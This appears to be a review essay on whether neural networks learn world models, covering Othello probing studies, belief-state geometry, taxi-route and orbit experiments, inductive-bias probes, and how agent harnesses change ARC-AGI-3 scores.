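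One reply is that control is moving into the model. Sang and colleagues, whose survey appeared six months before *The Cartesian Cut in Agentic AI*, describe how reinforcement learning is replacing hand-written rules for planning, tool use and memory. In *AutoCompact*, a later example, the model decides when to compact. *The Cartesian Cut in Agentic AI* accepts that this shift is happening and expects it to continue, but it defines the boundary by how an agent runs, however it was trained. Even in *AutoCompact*, the model keeps only what it wrote in the summary and what it can look up again. The reply therefore holds for who makes the decisions, but much less for how narrow the channel is.

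The runtime may also matter less for success than the argument implies. In *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, Vats and Golev tested two models with three runtimes on 50 tasks. The runtime changed the number of tokens per solved task by a factor of up to 40, but changed each model's success rate by at most 8 percentage points. This is a small test, and other tasks might depend more on the runtime. *Learning to Remember* (2026) adds that when a runtime improves results, it is hard to tell whether the agent remembers better or just has more convenient tools.

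The division also affects what good performance shows about a model's weights. The theorem by Richens and colleagues applies to whatever makes the choices, which here is the model together with its runtime and stored notes. If an agent works well on a large program because it keeps an accurate description of the program in a file, the file, rather than the weights, could satisfy the theorem.

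## What tests on trained networks have found

Researchers have mostly studied what a network's weights contain, apart from any notes and tools, by training small networks on one artificial task, such as a board game, where the true state is known at every step. Their tests measure different properties. A state is decodable if an observer can recover it from the network's activations, but decodable information may play no part in the network's behaviour. The network uses the state if altering the activations that encode it changes the output to match. The structure a network has learned is robust if the network's behaviour still fits it when the task or the conditions change.

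### Board positions in Othello networks

In Othello, two players take turns placing discs on an 8 × 8 board, and a move turns over any of the opponent's discs that it traps in a line. *Emergent World Representations* (2022) introduced Othello-GPT, a transformer that learned to predict the next move from the moves so far. Its training data contained no boards or rules. According to *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025), the network has 25 million parameters and predicts legal moves more than 99 per cent of the time.

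*Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) uses an analogy to explain what the researchers were looking for. An Othello player hears someone call out moves that are nearly always legal, then finds two kinds of seeds laid out in a grid that shows the exact position. The caller must therefore be keeping track of the board.

Researchers use probes to test whether a network keeps a record of the state. A probe is a small classifier that tries to identify some feature of the state from the network's activations. The 2022 study trained one probe for each square to classify it as empty, black or white. Always answering "empty" would be right 52.95 per cent of the time. The probes' success suggested that the network kept a record of the board. But each probe had two layers and could do some computation of its own, and a simple program can work out the board from the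 list of moves. The probes might therefore have done some of that work themselves.

*Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) removed most of this doubt by using linear probes, which only add up activations with fixed weights. Linear probes work here because the network records whether each disc belongs to the player about to move, so a black disc counts as "mine" on odd-numbered moves and "yours" on even-numbered ones. The researchers trained the probes on 3.5 million games and compared them with a probe on a network with random weights, where any success would have come from the probe itself. They then changed the activations to represent different contents on particular squares, and the network predicted moves that were legal on the altered board, which is evidence that it uses its representation of the board.

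An Othello network need not replay the game to work out the state of the board. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) found that a linear probe can recover the board even from a network with one layer, which cannot apply the moves one after another and has to combine them all at once. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, cite a 2024 analysis by jylin04 and others which found that an Othello network's internal computations were a bag of heuristics, not a coherent world model. But a network can have both. For example, one rule might be that a corner disc still belongs to whoever placed it, since nobody can trap a disc in a corner. Enough rules of this kind could give the state of every square, and the network could then use that board to find legal moves.

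In 2025, *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* repeated the work with seven model families, including LLaMA-2, Mistral and Qwen2.5, and reported more direct evidence that they learn the board. Because the researchers retrained these models on Othello moves, the result shows that the designs behind large language models can learn a board, but it does not show what such models learn from ordinary text.

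### Beliefs about a hidden state

A list of Othello moves determines the board, but in many processes the symbols so far leave the state uncertain. The best predictor then needs a belief, which is a probability for each possible state. Suppose someone tosses one of two bent coins, one that lands heads three times in four and one that lands heads one time in four, and has a 10 per cent chance of switching coins after every toss. A predictor that starts with no idea which coin is in use should give the heads-prone coin a probability of 70 per cent after one head, 80 per cent after two heads, and 45 per cent after a head and then a tail.

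Shai and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers represent belief state geometry in their residual stream*, looked for such beliefs in a transformer trained on Mess3, a process with three hidden states. A belief about the hidden state is three probabilities that add up to one, so it can be plotted as a point in a triangle. Each new symbol moves the point, and the points for all possible sequences form a fractal. The researchers recorded activations from the residual stream, the running list of numbers that each layer adds to and passes on. They found a linear function that turned these activations into points in a triangle that closely resembled the predicted fractal. Loss tended to be lower when the fractal was represented better.

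This is close to what the theory of causal states requires of an exactly optimal predictor. How much it adds to the evidence from predictions alone depends on the process. In the coin example, the chance of heads is 25 per cent plus half the probability of the heads-prone coin, so a prediction of 65 per cent for heads implies a belief of 80 per cent in that coin. A more demanding test would use a process in which different beliefs imply the same odds for the next symbol but different odds later on, because a network could merge those beliefs without predicting the next symbol any worse.

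*Constrained belief updates explain geometric structures in transformer representations* (2025) reports that the same geometry appears in recurrent networks, which read one symbol at a time and update a memory. It also explains how attention could build the geometry in a transformer by moving information between positions. The paper claims that transformers which minimise next-token loss must represent the probabilities of the entire future. But this has to be true only at the exact minimum, as with the machine that prints 1s in pairs.

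### Partial rules and shallow solutions

Nikankin and colleagues found in 2024 that a language model did arithmetic by combining many partial rules. For example, given 226 − 68, one rule might favour answers between 150 and 160, and another might favour answers that end in 8. Only 158 satisfies both, although neither rule subtracts. Correct answers are therefore poor evidence that a model has learned the column method taught in schools. Longer numbers would be a better test, because the column method works for numbers of any length and a collection of ranges doesn't.

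Rules can also replace a long chain of steps. Liu and colleagues studied shallow solutions to automata in 2022. An automaton is a machine that moves among a fixed set of states as it reads symbols. Vafa and colleagues used a very simple one, which they call a lattice, in which a walker starts at the left end of a line of five positions and at each step moves left, moves right or stays put. The walker never tries to go through the wall at either end. One could follow the walk step by step, but there is a quicker method:

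position = 1 + number of moves right − number of moves left

A transformer can count all the moves in parallel, so this method needs few layers. The shortcut gives the exact position after any number of steps and would fail only if the rules changed. For example, if the walker could push against a wall and stay where he was, two moves left and one right from the start would take him to position 2, but the formula would give 0. A network trained on walks without such pushes could have learned either method, and its predictions on those walks would not show which.

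The failure that Bachmann and Nagarajan found on their route-finding task in 2024 comes instead from teacher forcing, which means training on the correct earlier steps. They proposed predicting several tokens at once as a remedy, and researchers have since tried this, among other methods, on maps of real streets.

### Good routes from an incoherent map

In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (2024), Vafa and others trained GPT-2-type transformers on routes through Manhattan, constructed from the pickup and drop-off points of real taxi rides. The networks planned routes well, but the street map reconstructed from their predictions bore little resemblance to Manhattan, and their planning broke down when the researchers introduced detours.

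The study tested for coherence using a version of the idea behind causal states. Two routes to the same intersection should permit the same continuations, and routes to different intersections generally should not. *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement* (2026), which applies multi-token prediction to the same benchmark, describes one of the measures. For continuations that are legal after only one of two routes, it is how often the network assigns a probability above 1 per cent after that route and below 1 per cent after the other.

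A network can be highly accurate at each step and still have an incoherent map. If 99.9 per cent of its turns are legal, about 90 per cent of its 100-turn routes will contain no illegal turns. Its errors may also be concentrated on streets that efficient routes seldom use but a detour is likely to reach.

Later work suggests that the shape of the networks was part of the problem. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) used 48 layers, compared with 12 in the smaller networks of the 2024 study. Each layer was half as wide, so both designs have about 85 million weights in their layers by the usual formula. Adding depth improved the results substantially, while adding width made almost no difference. This would be expected if following a route takes a series of steps that each depend on the one before.

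The 2025 paper also changed the evaluation so that no test route required planning further ahead than the training routes did. A network that can't plan a very long route may produce an impossible turn even if its map is accurate, and the original test could have counted this as a fault in the map. Because the evaluations differ, the two papers' scores are not directly comparable. Even so, the 2024 result does not show that next-token training always produces incoherent maps.

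### What a network assumes when it has few examples

Vafa and colleagues developed a test, called an inductive-bias probe, to find out whether a network would apply what it had learned to a new task. Despite its name, the test does not read activations. It relies on the fact that a few examples are always compatible with many rules, so a learner has to favour some rules over others. The rules it favours are its inductive bias.

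In the lattice, for example, the researchers give each of the five positions a label, 0 or 1, at random. They fine-tune the network, which means training it a little further, on a small number of walks with the label of the final position. They then ask for the labels of new walks. A network that assumes that position is what matters will give the same label to any two walks that end in the same place. One that pays attention to the last move, say, will often give them different labels. Repeating this with many random labellings produces two scores:

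- respecting state: how consistently walks that end in the same position get the same label
- distinguishing state: how consistently walks that end in different positions get different labels across the labellings

Both scores are needed because a network that gave every walk the same label would score perfectly on respecting state without distinguishing any states. For Othello, the state is the board and the inputs are lists of moves. The table compares networks first trained to predict moves with networks that started the labelling task from random weights. The LSTM is an older kind of recurrent network.

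| Network | Lattice: respects | Lattice: distinguishes | Othello: respects | Othello: distinguishes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer, random start | 0.27 | 0.74 | 0.71 | 0.84 |
| Transformer, pretrained | 0.48 | 0.68 | 0.70 | 0.62 |
| LSTM, random start | 0.46 | 0.72 | 0.44 | 0.68 |
| LSTM, pretrained | 0.78 | 0.92 | 0.56 | 0.61 |
| Mamba, random start | 0.26 | 0.77 | 0.30 | 0.93 |
| Mamba, pretrained | 0.57 | 0.87 | 0.68 | 0.73 |

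Every pretrained network's top prediction was always legal on the lattice and was legal at least about 90 per cent of the time in Othello. But learning to predict Othello moves did not make the transformer more likely to treat two move sequences that lead to the same board alike, and it made the transformer worse at telling different boards apart. On the lattice, pretraining improved the LSTM on both measures. All the networks did better when the lattice had fewer positions.

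Vafa and colleagues then examined what the networks relied on instead. On the lattice, the walker can make all three moves from positions 2, 3 and 4, but can't move left from 1 or right from 5. The networks tended to group positions with the same legal moves, and did the same with Othello boards. When the researchers fine-tuned a Mamba network to predict the whole board, it often got squares wrong but still produced a board with the same legal moves as the real one.

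This grouping is enough to predict one move but not several, because the walker can move left twice from position 3 but only once from position 2. A network must distinguish the two positions to predict legal moves throughout a walk, so the probe shows what the network relies on in a new task, not everything its activations contain. Networks that did better on the probe also did better when fine-tuned on tasks such as predicting which colour had more discs on the board.

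### From orbits to forces

Vafa and colleagues applied the same method to physics. They trained a transformer with 109 million parameters to predict the positions of planets in 10 million simulated solar systems. In solar systems outside its training data, its predictions accounted for more than 99.99 per cent of the variation in position. Johannes Kepler could also predict orbits very accurately in the 17th century, by describing them as ellipses. Isaac Newton later derived the ellipses from laws of motion and gravity, which also explain much else. Vafa and colleagues asked whether the transformer had learned something like Newton's theory.

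Vafa and colleagues first fine-tuned the network on 100 small data sets whose answers were simple functions of the planets' masses, relative positions and relative velocities. It often gave similar answers for orbits in very different states and different answers for orbits in very similar ones. They then fine-tuned it to predict the force of gravity on a planet, which in Newton's theory is

force ∝ mass of planet × mass of sun / distance²

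When given 1 per cent of the true forces in our solar system, the network predicted the rest poorly. After fine-tuning it on another 10,000 solar systems, the researchers used a program to search for the formula that best described its predictions. They did this for five separate samples and got five different formulas, one of which made the force proportional to cos(cos(2.19 × mass)). For a comparison model that received the true masses, positions and velocities, the search found Newton's law every time.

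The comparison is somewhat unfair to the transformer. The force on a planet is proportional to the planet's mass, but that mass has almost no effect on its path around a much heavier sun. The sun's slight movement could reveal the planet's mass, but the transformer received positions on a grid with cells about 2 million kilometres wide, and even Jupiter shifts our Sun by less than that. So a network that had learned Newton's laws perfectly could still get the size of the force wrong in an unfamiliar solar system. This doesn't explain the poor predictions for our own solar system, where the transformer could have learned each planet's mass from the examples, or why three of the five formulas left out distance.

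The probe also tests for only one theory at a time. If the transformer had learned Kepler's ellipses, it would have had an accurate model of planets' positions and motion but could still have failed to predict forces. The result does show that this network, despite predicting orbits extremely well, did not generalise from few examples in line with Newton's theory. Vafa and colleagues mention that in 2023 Lemos and others recovered the law of gravity from a network trained on orbits, but that network had Newton's laws of motion built into its design.

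### Working out an unfamiliar game

Most of the networks in these studies were small, and all of them had trained on the task being tested. ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games from the ARC Prize Foundation, tests current frontier models on games they have not seen. According to Zeng, Wang and colleagues in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, a player receives a 64 × 64 grid of coloured cells and a list of legal actions. The player gets no explanation of what the objects are, what the actions do or what counts as winning. A language model has to keep what it finds out about the game in its context or notes.

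The score depends on how many actions a player needs, as The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* explains:

score on a level = (human actions / AI actions)², up to a maximum of 1

At launch, the human figure was the number of actions taken by the second-best of ten first-time players. A model that takes twice as many actions scores 25 per cent. Thinking doesn't count as an action, but repeating an experiment because the model has forgotten the result does.

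The best score at the release in March 2026 was 0.37 per cent, or 0.50 per cent after a rescoring in April. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* reports that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 reached 30.2 per cent in July, up from the previous record of 7.8 per cent. In September, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gave two sets of results for one model, each from a different harness, the runtime that connects the model to the game. The Standard harness carries forward only the notes that the model selects. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between actions and compacts long conversations.

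| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

Because the weights are the same in both columns, much of the difficulty on the Standard harness must lie in retaining what the model has worked out. A low score there doesn't show that the model can't work out the rules. More reasoning helps a good deal when the model has only its notes, but hardly at all when it has a fuller record. In the row without reasoning, there is little or no hidden reasoning to preserve, yet the score still rises from 35 to 97 per cent, presumably because the model keeps a better record of what it saw and did.

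OpenAI had found a similar effect with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that the model's score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent when the harness kept its reasoning and compacted old context. The model also wrote about a sixth as many tokens. The official harness at the time discarded the reasoning after each action, so the model had to interpret the game afresh every turn. OpenAI has an interest in a higher score, but according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, François Chollet, a co-founder of ARC Prize, accepted general settings of this kind as fair and ruled out only harnesses made specially for the benchmark.

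Custom harnesses can raise scores further without any change to the weights. Zeng and colleagues had models write the rules of each game as a program, test it against what had happened so far and use it to plan. They report scores of about 99 per cent on the public games with Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Fable 5, but they reran games with low scores and kept the better result, and ARC Prize has not verified the figure. Harnesses can also transfer badly to other games. In an earlier test, Claude Opus 4.6 with a hand-built harness scored 97.1 per cent on a familiar game and 0 per cent on an unfamiliar one.

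By late November 2026, ARC Prize's *Results* listed GPT-6.2 at 100 per cent, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at 99.1 and Claude Fable 5.2 at 97.7. The harness isn't named on the page, but the figure for GPT-6 matches the Provider Adapter result, so these scores are not comparable with 62.7 per cent. Some other recent models scored far lower. Inkling 2 Small scored 2.6 per cent on ARC-AGI-3, although it scored 81.7 per cent on ARC-AGI-2, an earlier benchmark of static puzzles.

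GPT-6 Astra's notes look much like world models. They record where objects are, how they interact and which actions have to come next, in a shorthand the model made up for each game. In a separate test where it could run code, it wrote a program that checked its predictions about a maze game against what it observed. With the Provider Adapter harness and maximum reasoning, it needed fewer actions than the median successful human on 96 per cent of levels, which is hard to explain by trial and error.

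It is less clear how far the ability extends. Models released after March 2026 may have trained on similar puzzles, since the format was public. The Decoder reports a test of this possibility on Witness, a private set of puzzle games by Guanghan Ning. Claude Opus 5 improved much less there than on ARC-AGI-3, and it scored below its predecessor, Opus 4.8, on a game that combined rules in an unfamiliar way. ARC Prize itself says the games in ARC-AGI-3 don't represent the complexity of the real world, because they are deterministic and have fixed goals.

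### Whether the findings conflict

The Othello studies disagree less than they seem to, because their findings can all be true of the same network. Probes can decode the board from the activations, and interventions show that the network uses the board to predict legal moves. Vafa and colleagues show that networks fine-tuned on a few examples of another task often don't rely on the board. The linear probes learned where the board was encoded from millions of games, while fine-tuning has to pick out a useful feature from a small data set. Features that indicate legal moves may be easier to find, because the network's original output depended directly on them.

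A network can therefore use a state for one purpose but not for another. One could test this directly by fine-tuning an Othello network to predict which colour has more discs, then altering the activations for a few discs and checking whether the answer changes.

The taxi studies disagree about whether next-token training or too few layers caused the incoherent maps. Running the 2024 tests, including the detours, on shallow and deep networks of the same size would help decide between these explanations.

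ARC-AGI-3 mostly measures behaviour under new conditions. GPT-6 Astra's notes also make some of the state readable without a probe, but an accurate note about the game may not determine the next move, especially when the harness also preserves hidden reasoning. One could test this by changing a coordinate in the notes and seeing whether the model goes to the wrong place.
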